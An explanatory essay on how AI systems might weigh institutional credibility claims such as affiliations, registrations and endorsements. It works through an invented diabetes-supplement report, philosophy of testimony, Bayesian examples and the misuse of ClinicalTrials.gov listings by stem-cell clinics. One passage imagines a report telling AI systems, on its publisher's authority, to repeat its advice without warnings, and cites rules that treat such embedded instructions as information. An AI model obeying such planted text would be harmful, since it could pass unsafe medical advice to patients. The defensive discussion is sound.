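# How AI systems should assess institutional credibility claims made by document authors

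## Institutional credibility claims and the systems that read them

An institutional credibility claim is a statement in or around a document that invites trust by tying its author or publisher to an institution, a register, a title or an endorsement. Examples include a university's name printed under an author's name and a charity number at the foot of a web page. Language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now read many of these claims for people who may never open the document. How much weight a model should give them is a practical question for anyone who builds or uses such a system.

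Consider an invented case. A body calling itself the International Council for Glucose Safety publishes a report in which the author tells people with type 2 diabetes that a supplement lets them cut their medication. Neither the council nor the report exists. A reader who looked the report over would find five claims to institutional standing:

- the publisher's name, with "International" and "Council" in it
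- a company registration number
- a trial registration number, the identifier that a public database of clinical trials gives to a study when its organisers enter it
- a DOI (digital object identifier), the kind of permanent reference number that journal articles carry
- the author's affiliation to a university

A patient who reduced their tablets because of these five would be acting on information about the publisher, not the supplement, and the publisher supplied most of that information.

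### Five kinds of claim

Claims of this sort differ in what they assert and, more usefully, in who would be able to confirm them.

| Kind | What the author asserts | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | A person works at, studied at or belongs to an institution | The institution |
| Registration | A register has an entry for the organisation, the study or the document | The keeper of the register |
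| Accreditation or licence | An authority has examined the holder against a standard and allowed it to operate or practise | That authority |
| Endorsement | Another body approves of a particular document, product or event | The endorsing body |
| The organisation's own name | The publisher is what its name suggests | Nobody but the organisation |

Three of the glucose report's five claims are registrations. Public and private bodies keep registers. Some test applicants before listing them, and others only record what applicants tell them. Respectable organisations display registrations too. The International Diabetes Federation, an umbrella body for national diabetes associations, gives its Belgian business register number in its privacy notice. The number identifies a legal entity, and an entity with no knowledge of diabetes can also have one.

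Accreditation and licensing usually involve some examination of the holder, and they apply to particular periods. TruMerit's *Credentials Fraud Detection and Prevention* describes how the organisation checks applicants' professional credentials, including whether a school's accreditation was active while the applicant studied there. An endorsement applies to a particular thing. The International Society for Pediatric and Adolescent Diabetes (ISPAD) lists the events it endorses on its website, including a course for diabetes educators in Africa. That endorsement covers the course but not anything else the organisers may publish. The glucose report has neither accreditation nor endorsement, which is easy to miss on a page with so many numbers.

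An organisation's name works differently, through what readers already assume. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of which sources language models prefer when facts conflict, uses two terms from earlier research on credibility. Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions about a type of source, and reputed credibility rests on reports from third parties. The name "International Council" relies on presumed credibility, while the university affiliation is an attempt to borrow reputed credibility from the university.

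### Why readers lean on these signals

Nobody can check every subject alone. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, from the link between smoking and lung cancer to the diagnosis of his own irregular heartbeat. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, and he doubts that he has the mathematical ability to follow the evidence for relativity. On his account, a layperson can have a different type of reason. Suppose that A, an expert, has evidence for a proposition *p*, while B, a layperson, has none but can reasonably think that A does. B's reasons help show that A knows the subject, but they add nothing to the case for *p* itself.

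An institutional credibility claim offers the reader reasons of B's type. Hardwig concedes that someone who cannot judge the evidence is also badly placed to judge the expert. Good questions will expose only the more obvious quacks, and asking other experts helps but only lengthens the chain of dependence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, finds the same difficulty in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* uses the term "Vulnerability problem" for the general predicament that hearers depend on the reliability and sincerity of other people, who are often strangers.

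Philosophers disagree about what the layperson should do next. Hardwig argues that a layperson cannot rationally refuse to defer to someone they acknowledge as an expert, and that a patient should not read up on an illness and then make their own diagnosis. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, prefers that the patient question the doctor. He treats argument from expert opinion as defeasible, meaning that it can be reasonable to accept but may be defeated by new facts. He also warns that a halo effect around authorities makes anyone who questions them look presumptuous. Walton's approach seems to fit self-asserted credibility claims better, because Hardwig's duty to defer begins once the reader has acknowledged the expert, and the claim is an attempt to win that acknowledgement.

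A language model is also an unusual kind of layperson. It has been trained on more medical text than any patient has read and can often assess the glucose report's advice directly. But it cannot rerun the trial or tell from the text alone whether the author works at the university.

### Four questions that readers run together

Walton points out that "credibility" can refer to expertise or to reliability. With a document like the glucose report it helps to split the matter further and ask four things separately:

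- Is the claim true?
- Does the status imply competence in this subject?
- Is the author being honest here?
- Is the content of the document right?

A reader can check records to confirm that the named author holds a post at the university, but this does not establish that the person made the claims in the document. *Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) lists critical questions that Walton devised for appeals to experts, including what the expert actually asserted. The professor named on the glucose report might exist and hold the post but never have seen the report.

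Competence is always specific to a field. Walton's list has a separate question about the expert's field, and Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs within a given domain, does better there than the vast majority of people, and can use that knowledge to answer new questions. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, rightly or wrongly. So a chair in civil engineering is a real distinction, but it doesn't show that its holder knows about diabetes drugs, and a company registration doesn't show competence in any field. The same point applies to attempts to score whole publishers. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a study of how language models weigh testimony, adopts a criticism from earlier work that a single global rating for a source ignores how credibility varies with the claim.

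A competent person may also lack access to the facts. In one of Goldman's examples, a man sits in a car with his eyes closed and listens to someone nearby describe the passing traffic. He opens his eyes and finds that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A diabetes specialist who puts their name to a trial without seeing its data is in much the same position as the speaker.

An author's honesty can vary from one document to the next, so it has to be judged for each document. A specialist whose journal articles are scrupulous may be less honest about a supplement if they own shares in the company that makes it. People who judge trustworthiness for practical purposes do not always assess honesty separately. Walton describes an interview study in which Australian officials looking for trustworthy researchers to consult valued competence, integrity and benevolence. "Benevolence" there meant commitment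 to the policy reform agenda, which has little to do with whether the research is sound.

The last consideration is the content, since competent and honest people are wrong fairly often. Walton cites the writer David Freedman's conclusion that about two thirds of the findings published in leading medical journals turned out to be wrong. Hardwig defines an expert by sustained and systematic inquiry, so an expert can still be wrong. *AuthorityBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well language models perceive the authority of sources, similarly treats authority as a property that a publisher has before anyone looks at the content.

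Advice can also be correct when the credential attached to it is false, as when someone puts a false letterhead on standard medical advice. Walton uses the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between rebutters and undercutters. A rebutter gives a reason to think that a conclusion is false, while an undercutter shows that the reason offered for the conclusion doesn't support it. For example, someone who sees a red-looking object may learn that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its appearance no longer shows that it is. A false affiliation undercuts the glucose report's advice without rebutting it. It also makes the trial data less trustworthy, because the reader has only the author's word for them, and an author who lied about an employer may have lied about the data too.

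### Self-asserted, issuer-confirmed and laundered

All five of the glucose report's claims are self-asserted until somebody checks them, meaning they rest only on the word of the person who benefits from them. Typing a university's name takes seconds, and documents that look like proof are getting easier to produce. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Addressing Credential Fraud in Higher Education* (2025) warns of the growing use of AI to create fraudulent transcripts and fake diplomas.

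A claim is issuer-confirmed when the institution it names has confirmed it through a channel the author does not control. Professional credential evaluators consider the channel important. WENR's *How to Spot a Fake*, a guide to avoiding degree-mill scams, recommends a verification request or documents sent directly by the awarding institution. TruMerit requires institutions that use its transfer portal to communicate on the platform itself or from an official email address. ISPAD's endorsement of the African course is likewise issuer-confirmed for a reader who finds it on ISPAD's own site, but the same sentence in the organisers' brochure would be self-asserted.

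An issuer can confirm only what it knows. A university can confirm that it employs the author, but it will probably have no view on the supplement. The issuer must also be credible, since a diploma mill will confirm its own diplomas. WENR therefore tells evaluators to check that the institution is recognized in its home country before they examine the document.

Credential laundering means making an easily obtained, self-declared or irrelevant status look like institutional approval, often by passing it through a respected register or publisher. The term has no standard definition and overlaps with ordinary fraud, though the usual examples of fraud are cruder. The Learn & Work Ecosystem Library's *Fraudulent Credentials* lists falsified diplomas, diplomas from made-up institutions, degrees the applicant never earned and expired licences. Each of these involves something false or out of date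 that a check with the right body should reveal.

A laundered credential can be genuine. Suppose the people behind the glucose report really did form a company, enter a trial in a database and obtain a DOI. The company number, trial number and DOI would all be valid, but a reader who checked only those might think three institutions had endorsed the advice, when the organisers had done little more than fill in three forms.

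### How a document reaches a model

Someone who opens the glucose report in a browser sees a letterhead and an address bar, and perhaps a notice about a digital signature. A language model often gets none of these. The report can reach it by several routes. A user may paste a passage into the chat or upload the file. The company running the system may have software that retrieves passages from a collection of stored documents and places them in front of the model. Or the model may be working as a search agent, which issues web searches, reads the results and writes an answer. (A deep research agent does this over many steps and writes a report.)

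The information an AI system receives about a document's source depends on how the text reaches it. Pasted text includes only what the user copied, which may be the author's affiliation but not a statement about who funded the work. A retrieval system typically cuts documents into short passages, so a paragraph from page nine may arrive without the details on the title page.

Web access preserves somewhat more. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documents the feature that lets its Claude models open web pages. When the model decides to fetch a page, the tool retrieves the full text, extracting it automatically from PDFs, and gives it to the model with the page's address and the time of retrieval. Other information may be lost. The tool does not support pages that JavaScript assembles in the browser, it cuts off documents that exceed a length limit set by the developer, and it may return a stored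 copy older than the live page. In the newer version, Claude can also write code to filter a page before reading it. A filter that kept only the passages on dosage would remove the footer and any disclaimer in it.

Text extraction generally favours an author who claims an institutional affiliation. It preserves a line naming a university department but tends to drop a cryptographic signature that could have shown who issued the file, because the signature is not part of the text. Some systems also give the model images of the pages. These preserve the letterhead, but anyone can paste a university's crest into a document.

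### Evidence and orders

A model may be reading text from up to three parties at once. The user asks the question. The operator, such as a pharmacy chain with a chatbot on its website, deploys the system. The document author wrote the material that the model reads to answer the question. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, reserves the word "principals" for Anthropic, operators and users, the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to. It classes documents, search results and tool outputs as "conversational inputs". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise names OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions.

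One person can fill two of these roles. A scientist who uploads her own paper for editing is both user and document author. Her request to shorten the abstract is an instruction, but a sentence in the paper telling readers to stop taking a drug is not.

A document author's claim to be a doctor bears on whether to believe the document. Users' claims about themselves raise a separate issue. Askell and colleagues discuss a user who claims to be a nurse and asks about medication overdoses, and that claim bears on what the model should be willing to tell the user.

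Some document authors use institutional standing to give AI systems instructions. Suppose the glucose report included a line telling AI systems, on the Council's authority, to repeat its advice without warnings. The Council's standing would then serve as a reason to obey, whereas the author's affiliation serves as evidence that the advice is sound. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat instructions inside a document as information, and an earlier OpenAI rule, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, set the same requirement. These rules apply no matter who signed the document, so a real diabetes federation would have no more power to command the model than an invented one.

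No comparable rule can settle how much weight a claim deserves as evidence. Askell and colleagues ask the model to use judgement, placing reasonable trust in a well-established programming tool and treating unreliable websites with scepticism. This advice is sensible but hard to apply when most of what the model knows about a website's reliability comes from the people who wrote the site.

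## How far a credential should change belief

A credential is evidence about the publisher that displays it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much that evidence is worth. The rule is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

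The likelihood ratio is how much more often the evidence appears when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

### The publisher

Suppose a model is assessing whether the International Council for Glucose Safety, an invented body, is a reliable research organisation or an imitator that has copied the look of one. The model starts by giving the council a 30% chance of being reliable, which is odds of 0.43. All the percentages in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

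The council displays a registration number. Suppose that 90% of genuine research bodies display one and that 80% of imitators do too. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.80, or 1.125, so the odds rise to 0.48 and the probability to about 0.33. Someone who reasons that almost every real research body has a registration number, and so does this one, is using the 90% but ignoring the 80%, which matters just as much.

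A missing registration would be more informative. 10% of genuine bodies lack one, compared with 20% of imitators, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5 and the probability that the body is genuine falls to about 0.18.

Now suppose someone asks the university whether the author has the affiliation printed on the report. The university confirms it for 70% of genuine bodies and 2% of imitators. The likelihood ratio is 35, so a confirmation raises the probability that the body is genuine from 0.30 to about 0.94.

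If confirmation fails, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.98, or about 0.31, and the probability drops to about 0.12. Some probability remains because 30% of genuine bodies would fail the same check, for instance when a staff page is out of date or the university doesn't reply. A flat denial from the university would have a much lower ratio.

### The medical claim

A patient wants to know whether the supplement lets people cut their medication, and the publisher's reliability bears on that only indirectly. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) models a similar indirect link for scientific instruments that may be faulty. In the model, a source is either fully reliable or fully unreliable. A reliable source reports a claim if and only if it is true, while an unreliable source reports it with the same probability, *a*, whether or not it is true.

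Let *r* be the probability that the source is reliable. If the claim is true, the report appears with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source would make the report, so the probability is (1 − *r*)*a*. The likelihood ratio of the report is therefore

[*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] / [(1 − *r*)*a*]

This equals 1 plus the odds that the source is reliable divided by *a*. When *r* is zero, the ratio is 1 and the report provides no evidence. *Resist and Update* (2026), a benchmark for how language models revise their answers, uses a similar rule in its scoring. It treats a user's disagreement as evidence in proportion to the user's stated reliability and gives no weight to prestige alone.

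Suppose that the medical claim starts at 10%, since a supplement that could replace diabetes drugs would be a surprise, and that *a* is 0.5. The three results for the publisher then give three results for the claim:

- With the registration displayed, *r* is 0.33 and the claim reaches about 18%.
- With the affiliation confirmed, *r* is 0.94 and the claim reaches about 78%.
- After a failed confirmation, *r* is 0.12 and the claim reaches about 12%.

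With no credential at all, the report would have taken the claim to about 17%. The registration number adds less than one percentage point.

In this model, an unlikely claim is also evidence about whoever makes it. A reliable source would make this claim only if it were true, which has a 10% chance, while an unreliable one would make it half the time. The council's claim therefore multiplies the odds of its being reliable by 0.2. This lowers the probability that the council is reliable from 94% to 75% with the affiliation confirmed, and from 33% to 9% with only the registration.

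The 78% is also too high because it assumes that a reliable organisation is never wrong about whether patients can cut their medication. The organisation can only run a trial and report the result, which may be misleading. Bovens and Hartmann's full model accounts for this with one probability that the trial comes out positive if the claim is true and another if it is false. If those are 90% and 10%, the 78% becomes 44%. Even if the publisher were certain to be honest, the report would raise the probability of the claim only to 50%, because it started so low.

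Language models do not reliably make such calculations unaided. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they revise beliefs within a conversation. But Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found in *BayesBench* that larger models did better and occasionally matched the rule.

### Why cost matters

How informative a credential is depends heavily on how many people have it without the quality it is meant to show, and that depends on how much effort and money they need to get it. In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) worked out this principle for an employer who cannot tell in advance which applicants are productive but can see how much education they have. Education distinguishes the applicants only if the productive ones can get it with less effort or money.

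In Spence's numerical example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5, and it makes nobody more productive. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would keep only 0.5 after paying for 1.5 units, so they do better to go without and earn 1. More productive workers would keep 1.25, so they do better to get the education. The employer can then use education to tell the two groups apart perfectly.

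If the education is equally hard for everyone to get, both groups make the same choice and the employer learns nothing from it. Spence also describes a stable outcome in which everyone gets the education and it conveys no information, but nobody stops because an applicant without it would be paid less. Displayed registrations may be close to this state. Genuine bodies and imitators both keep displaying them because a missing one would look bad.

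A credential should change belief more when it is much harder for a false claimant to produce than for an honest one. A register that charged everyone a high fee might keep out small patient charities while a profitable supplement company paid without difficulty. Confirming an affiliation is better evidence, because someone who holds the post can do it with an email, while someone who doesn't would have to deceive the university or get its help. Either of them could easily print the affiliation on a report. Similarly, a doctorate takes years to earn, but a model that sees "PhD" after a name has seen only letters that anyone can type.

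Spence separates signals, which people can alter, from indices such as age, which they can't. An organisation's age should be an index, but a web page can give any founding date its author chooses, so a model that sees only the page has no indices to use.

Reputation can partly substitute for cost in making a credential credible. Spence points out that people who expect to return to a market have a reason to be accurate, and that costs take the place of reputation for those who appear rarely. A supplement seller who can abandon one council and set up another has little reputation to lose.

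The ratio falls as more imitators display a registration. If only 10% of them did, the ratio would be 9, and the registration would raise the council's probability of being reliable from 30% to 79%. If 40% did, the probability would rise to 49%, and if 80% did, to 33%. Once imitators display registrations as often as genuine bodies do, a registration is no evidence of reliability, even if the register's rules haven't changed.

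### Several signals from one form

Suppose a search agent looks up the council and finds a company number, a registered address, a named director, a founding date and an entry in a business directory, each of which would have a likelihood ratio of 2 on its own. If the director supplied all these details on one registration form and the directory copied the register, the agent has found one signal five times. The combined ratio is still about 2, so the agent's estimate for the council should rise from 30% to about 46%. Multiplying the five ratios would give 32 and wrongly raise the estimate to 93%.

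Ratios can be multiplied only if each one measures what a signal adds to those already counted. Goldman proves this for experts who agree with each other. If X and Y both believe a claim, their combined ratio is X's own ratio multiplied by a second fraction, which is the chance that Y agrees with X when the claim is true divided by the chance that Y agrees with X when it is false. If Y follows X blindly, both chances are 1, so the fraction is 1 and Y adds nothing. Someone who agrees with X 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds nothing if the rate is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

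The glucose report's trial number and DOI add little evidence of credibility beyond its company number. All three come from separate forms, but an imitator willing to fill in the first will probably fill in the others.

Bovens and Hartmann prove that, in their model, a second positive report from the same instrument always adds support, because an unreliable instrument answers at random and is less likely than a reliable one to give the same answer twice. Applied to the glucose report, the model strangely implies that the registered council could raise the probability of its claim from 18% to about 25% by printing it twice. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau criticises the model for treating unreliable sources as randomisers. The criticism seems clearly right for documents, because someone selling a supplement will recommend it every time. The model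 is therefore suitable for a single report but not for repeated reports from the same source.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Credentials are only part of the evidence an outsider can use to judge an expert. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might have when two experts disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. A language model's position differs from the novice's, and some of these kinds of evidence are more useful to it than others.

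Arguments are probably more useful to a model. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true. Novices can't check these statements, but they can watch a debate and notice that one expert answers every objection while the other doesn't. He warns against relying on quick, smooth answers, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give those too. The glucose report includes no opposing expert, and a language model could have written it smoothly in a minute. But a model can assess much that would be esoteric to a patient, such as whether an eight-week trial could show that stopping a drug is safe.

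This ability puts a model somewhere between a novice and a colleague. Goldman notes that scientists judge one another partly by their own opinions on the subject, which his novices cannot do. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* says it is extremely unpromising for novices to try to settle the issue for themselves, because experts have the advantage of training. A model has a better chance than a novice of settling a question about routine diabetes care.

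A search agent can easily find other experts who agree with a claim, but their agreement is hard to interpret because they may not have reached it independently. Ten web pages that recommend a supplement may all rely on one press release. Goldman thinks a novice can often presume some independence among scientists, because they have reasons to criticise each other. A search agent should not presume the same of web pages that sell the same product.

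Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because an institution certifies people when it believes they have mastered its methods and know what it regards as the basic facts. A credential is therefore only as good as the certifier's expertise. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was doubtful despite their many qualifications. A model can use a credential as evidence once the issuer has confirmed it.

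Evidence of interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. In the reliability model, a financial interest raises *a*, because an unreliable publisher that sells a supplement will almost always recommend it. Raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the probability of the medical claim from 78% to 66%, even when the affiliation is confirmed. An AI system can make this adjustment if the page discloses the funding or has a "buy now" button, but not if the author hides the connection.

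Goldman suggests that track records may be a novice's best evidence. Only a specialist can predict today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see for themselves. People who are repeatedly right about such things must know something that others don't. A search agent could in principle compare a publisher's old claims with later trials. The council has no old claims, and most bodies set up to promote one product won't have any either.

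### Trust by default or only with grounds

Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs any evidence about a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the two main positions non-reductionism and reductionism. Non-reductionists hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. Reductionists require positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and these reasons must not rest on testimony.

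Reductionists argue against trust by default using the example of an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. A reader may have no particular reason to doubt the blogger, but believing the post still looks gullible. Their opponents object to requiring positive reasons for trust, using the example of a traveller in a new country who asks a stranger the way to a hotel. The traveller knows almost nothing about the stranger, yet seems justified in believing the answer. Young children are a harder case for reductionists, since they learn from their parents long before they can check whether their parents are reliable.

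Both sides would probably agree that the glucose report warrants doubt. For a non-reductionist, its conflict with standard medical advice is a reason to doubt it, and so is any failed attempt to confirm the affiliation. A reductionist would add that the affiliation line cannot supply the missing grounds for believing the report, because it is more testimony from the same author.

A language model may be unable to meet the reductionist requirement in its strict form, because nearly everything it knows comes from text that people wrote, and an email from the university is testimony too. The encyclopedia describes a similar difficulty for humans, who can check what Alice told them only by asking Bill, and can check Bill only by asking someone else. Some philosophers therefore defend hybrid views, on which a hearer needs only modest positive reasons if the speaker is reliable. A workable version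 for AI systems requires grounds from a source that the document's author doesn't control.

The dispute matters more for an anonymous page with nothing suspicious about it, such as an unsigned note that a museum closes on Mondays. A non-reductionist would accept the note. A reductionist would want something more, though the context might be enough, for example if the note appeared on a long-running local travel site. In the reliability model, they disagree about the value of *r* before any evidence. If the Monday closing has a 50% prior probability and *a* is again 0.5, a default *r* of 0.8 raises it to 90%, while an *r* of 0.3 raises it only to 65%.

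The medical claim starts at 10%, and even the trusting default of 0.8 raises it only to 50%. Trusting anonymous documents would therefore be fairly harmless for museum hours, but it would leave a patient with even odds on whether taking fewer tablets is safe.

Philosophers also disagree about how to treat testimony from someone who has proved to be an authority. Linda Zagzebski holds that it replaces the hearer's other reasons. Critics such as Jennifer Lackey reply that this would justify people in believing an otherwise reliable pastor who told them that women are inferior to men. These critics would add the testimony to the hearer's other reasons, as Bayes' rule does by multiplying the existing odds. A model that followed Zagzebski would have to set aside what it already knew about diabetes once it recognised the author as an authority.

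### If the inputs are wrong

Every input in the example is a guess, and multiplying guesses gives an answer that looks more exact than it is, so the figure of 78% deserves little confidence. Changing the inputs shows how much the conclusions depend on them. The table gives the probability of the medical claim after the report, with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption changed | No credential | Registration displayed | Affiliation confirmed | Confirmation failed |
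|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 18% | 78% | 12% |
| Council starts at 10% reliable, not 30% | 12% | 12% | 49% | 11% |
| Council starts at 60% reliable | 31% | 33% | 92% | 18% |
| 10% of imitators get an affiliation confirmed, not 2% | 17% | 18% | 44% | 13% |
| *a* is 0.9, not 0.5 | 14% | 15% | 66% | 11% |
| Trials give the right answer 90% of the time, not always | 15% | 16% | 44% | 12% |

The first two columns are never more than two points apart. The gap would be small from any starting probability, because a ratio of 1.125 cannot move a probability by more than three percentage points. The small gap does depend on imitators displaying registrations nearly as often as genuine bodies do, so the conclusion would be wrong for a register that rejects most imitators.

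A confirmed affiliation always matters far more than a displayed registration, but its effect ranges widely, from 44% to 92%. The most fragile input is the estimate that 2% of imitators get an affiliation confirmed. If the university confirms only that a professor of that name works there, an imitator can pass by using a real professor's name without permission, and the true figure could be much higher. Confirmation that the professor wrote the report would be much harder to fake.

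The effect of a failed check depends on how often genuine bodies pass. If universities confirmed affiliations for 30% of genuine bodies, a failure would lower the probability that the council is reliable from 30% to 23%. If they confirmed 95%, a failure would lower that probability to 2%. A model that made one quick search should therefore conclude less from finding nothing than a model that searched the staff directory and wrote to the department.

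The choice of formula also adds uncertainty. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2021) compares Bovens and Hartmann's model with others and finds that the models differ subtly in their assumptions and behavior.

Some of the inputs could be measured, and there is related research on the HONcode, a seal that the Health on the Net Foundation gave to health websites. *The Value of Web-Based Patient Education Materials on Transarterial Chemoembolization*, a review of websites about a liver cancer treatment, found that sites with the seal scored higher on a checklist covering authorship, sources, dates and disclosure, but not significantly higher on the quality or completeness of their content. Only nine of the 78 website domains had the seal, so the review could easily have missed a moderate difference. The result still fits Burkell's observation that most seals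 for health websites involve checking proxies for quality instead of the content itself.

*Quality of Health Information on the Web* describes a more encouraging earlier study, in which Fallis and Frické (2002) found that accurate web pages about treating fever in children were more likely to display the HONcode logo, a .org address or a copyright notice. Measurements like these could replace some of the guesses, but only for the subject and period studied. Anyone can easily add a copyright notice, so a model should not assume that the association found in 2002 still holds.

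## What a registration shows and what it does not

A registration number is only as informative as the check behind it, and many registers check little more than whether a form is complete. Staff or software check the form for gaps and errors, then issue an identifier. The holder displays it beside the name of the respected body that keeps the register, and readers mistake it for that body's approval. Registers are useful for credential laundering because every statement involved can be true.

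### From a form to apparent approval

The US National Library of Medicine runs ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database of clinical trials, and publishes its procedures in enough detail for an outsider to follow each step. The library is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency.

An organisation first applies for an account on the National Library of Medicine's *Protocol Registration and Results System*, giving details of the study's sponsor and of a regulatory authority, which can be a national health authority or just an ethics committee. The applicant declares that the information is true "to the best of my knowledge".

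The applicant then describes the study. Software validates the entry, and staff at the National Library of Medicine review it manually. The library's *Report on the ClinicalTrials.gov Modernization Effort* calls this review "limited". The library's *ClinicalTrials.gov Protocol Registration Quality Control Review Criteria* (2018) set out what the reviewers look for. A single-group study must have one arm. "Safety" is too vague as the title of an outcome, and "until end of study" is too vague as a time frame. Titles must not end with a full stop. A study that is already enrolling people must report approval from an ethics board, unless it is exempt. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, has given the sponsor permission to test an unapproved product, the permission number must be in the correct format.

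The reviewers do not assess whether the study's design is appropriate, and the library warns that its review cannot ensure that the information is "truthful and non-misleading". Many of the mistakes reviewers catch are simple omissions. UCSF's guide to common errors, *ClinicalTrials.gov PRS Protocol Registration* (2026), lists records that give no study location or name no study official.

The people behind the invented glucose report could probably pass this review with an eight-week study of twelve patients and no comparison group, as long as they described it consistently and reported ethics approval. They would receive a trial number and a page on a government website.

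Once a clinic has registered a study, it can display the registration to patients. KFF Health News reported in *Warning* that StemGenex, a stem-cell clinic in California, told visitors to its website that its studies were "registered through The National Institutes of Health". This was true, but it did not support the clinic's further claim that patients could therefore choose a treatment "that focuses on both safety and efficacy". Paul Knoepfler, a stem-cell researcher, told KFF Health News that people tend to react to the database by thinking, "If a trial is listed here, it must be OK." Knoepfler used to send patients there himself, until he noticed what some of the listings were.

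The registry's assistant director, Rebecca Williams, told KFF Health News that the site relied heavily on the honour system and that a listing did not necessarily mean government endorsement.

### Stem-cell clinics on ClinicalTrials.gov

Linda Smith, a retired hospital administrator, found StemGenex through ClinicalTrials.gov while looking for a way to avoid knee surgery. When she called, the clinic told her that taking part would cost $14,000. She checked the listing again and found no mention of a charge. StemGenex denied charging for the study and said that patients paid for the treatment and could then volunteer for a separate study that observed their outcomes.

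According to PLOS's *Are Stem Cell Companies Abusing ClinicalTrials.gov?*, a study that only observes patients after a treatment does not need the FDA permission required for a new drug trial. A clinic can therefore sell an unapproved treatment, call the follow-up an observational study and register it without breaking the registry's rules.

Leigh Turner, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, looked for more cases in *ClinicalTrials.gov, stem cells and 'pay-to-participate' clinical studies* (2017). He searched the registry for "stem cells" together with "patient-sponsored", "patient-funded" and "self-funded", and found seven studies in which US companies openly stated that participants paid. He also went through a database of companies that sell stem-cell treatments directly to consumers and found 11 more studies, whose listings did not disclose the charges. EuroStemCell's *U.S. Businesses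 using ClinicalTrials.gov to market unproven and unlicensed stem cell interventions* describes one study that aimed to enrol 3,000 people at $6,000 or more each, supposedly to test cells from fat tissue on Parkinson's disease, emphysema, erectile dysfunction and many other conditions.

Eighteen studies are very few in a registry that had about 250,000 at the time. But Turner's method could find only companies that used one of his phrases or were already in the database of sellers, so the true number was probably higher. He judged many of the listings to be "little more than marketing exercises", based partly on their design. In an interview quoted by CIRM, California's stem-cell research agency, he accepted that the companies would call them genuine studies.

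Charging participants does not prove that a study is a sham. The FDA sometimes lets sponsors recover costs from them, and an NIH representative confirmed to the trade publication IRB Advisor that the registry accepts studies that charge. Turner's stronger complaint was that nobody at the registry checked whether the FDA had cleared the studies that needed clearance. Several companies said their treatments were exempt because the cells came from the patient's own body. Turner cited FDA documents that classify such cells as drugs or biological products.

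In March 2017 doctors reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that three women had gone blind after a Florida clinic injected stem cells into their eyes. Each had paid $5,000. Two of them learned of the supposed trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, according to Stanford Bio-X, a research institute. PLOS instead reports that two of the women saw the registration mentioned on the company's website and wrongly assumed that it covered their treatment. The consent form did not mention a trial.

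No one can know whether the women would have refused the injections without the listing. Thomas Albini, an ophthalmologist who treated them, told PLOS there was "no doubt" that some patients had mistaken a listing for a sign of federal review.

The registry responded mainly with warnings. In 2017 its website stated that a listing "does not reflect endorsement by the National Institutes of Health". IRB Advisor's *NIH Considers Action on Pay-to-Participate Trials* (2017) reported that by October that year NIH had put the disclaimer on every study record, so that people who arrived from a search engine would see it too. Bloomberg Law's *Sham Stem Cell Studies Force NIH to Weed Its Research Database* (2019) described a stronger disclaimer and calls from bioethicists for the registry to demand each study's full protocol. By early 2021 a search for stem-cell trials brought up a box linking to FDA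 warnings about clinics, but a search for a particular clinic's trials did not always do so.

Such warnings leave the listings in place. According to a news report quoted by the medical blog Respectful Insolence (2019), U.S. Stem Cell's trials stayed on the registry after a judge ruled that the FDA could stop the company's work. The trials' pages did not mention that the company's injections had blinded at least four people. An AI system that receives only a page's extracted text may miss even the warnings that exist.

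### "FDA registered" certificates

Companies that make or distribute medical devices for the US market generally have to register their premises with the FDA every year and list their devices. *China Office Sees Increase in Use of Misleading Medical Device Registration "Certificates"* (Shaw-Dore, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) explains that port staff review each shipment's registration and listing numbers, which have to be valid and match the product. The FDA's China office also contacts newly registered facilities in China every month to confirm where they are, what they make and whether they intend to ship to the United States.

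These checks can establish that a factory exists and makes devices, but not that the devices work. An entry in the database shows only that the company has given the FDA certain information.

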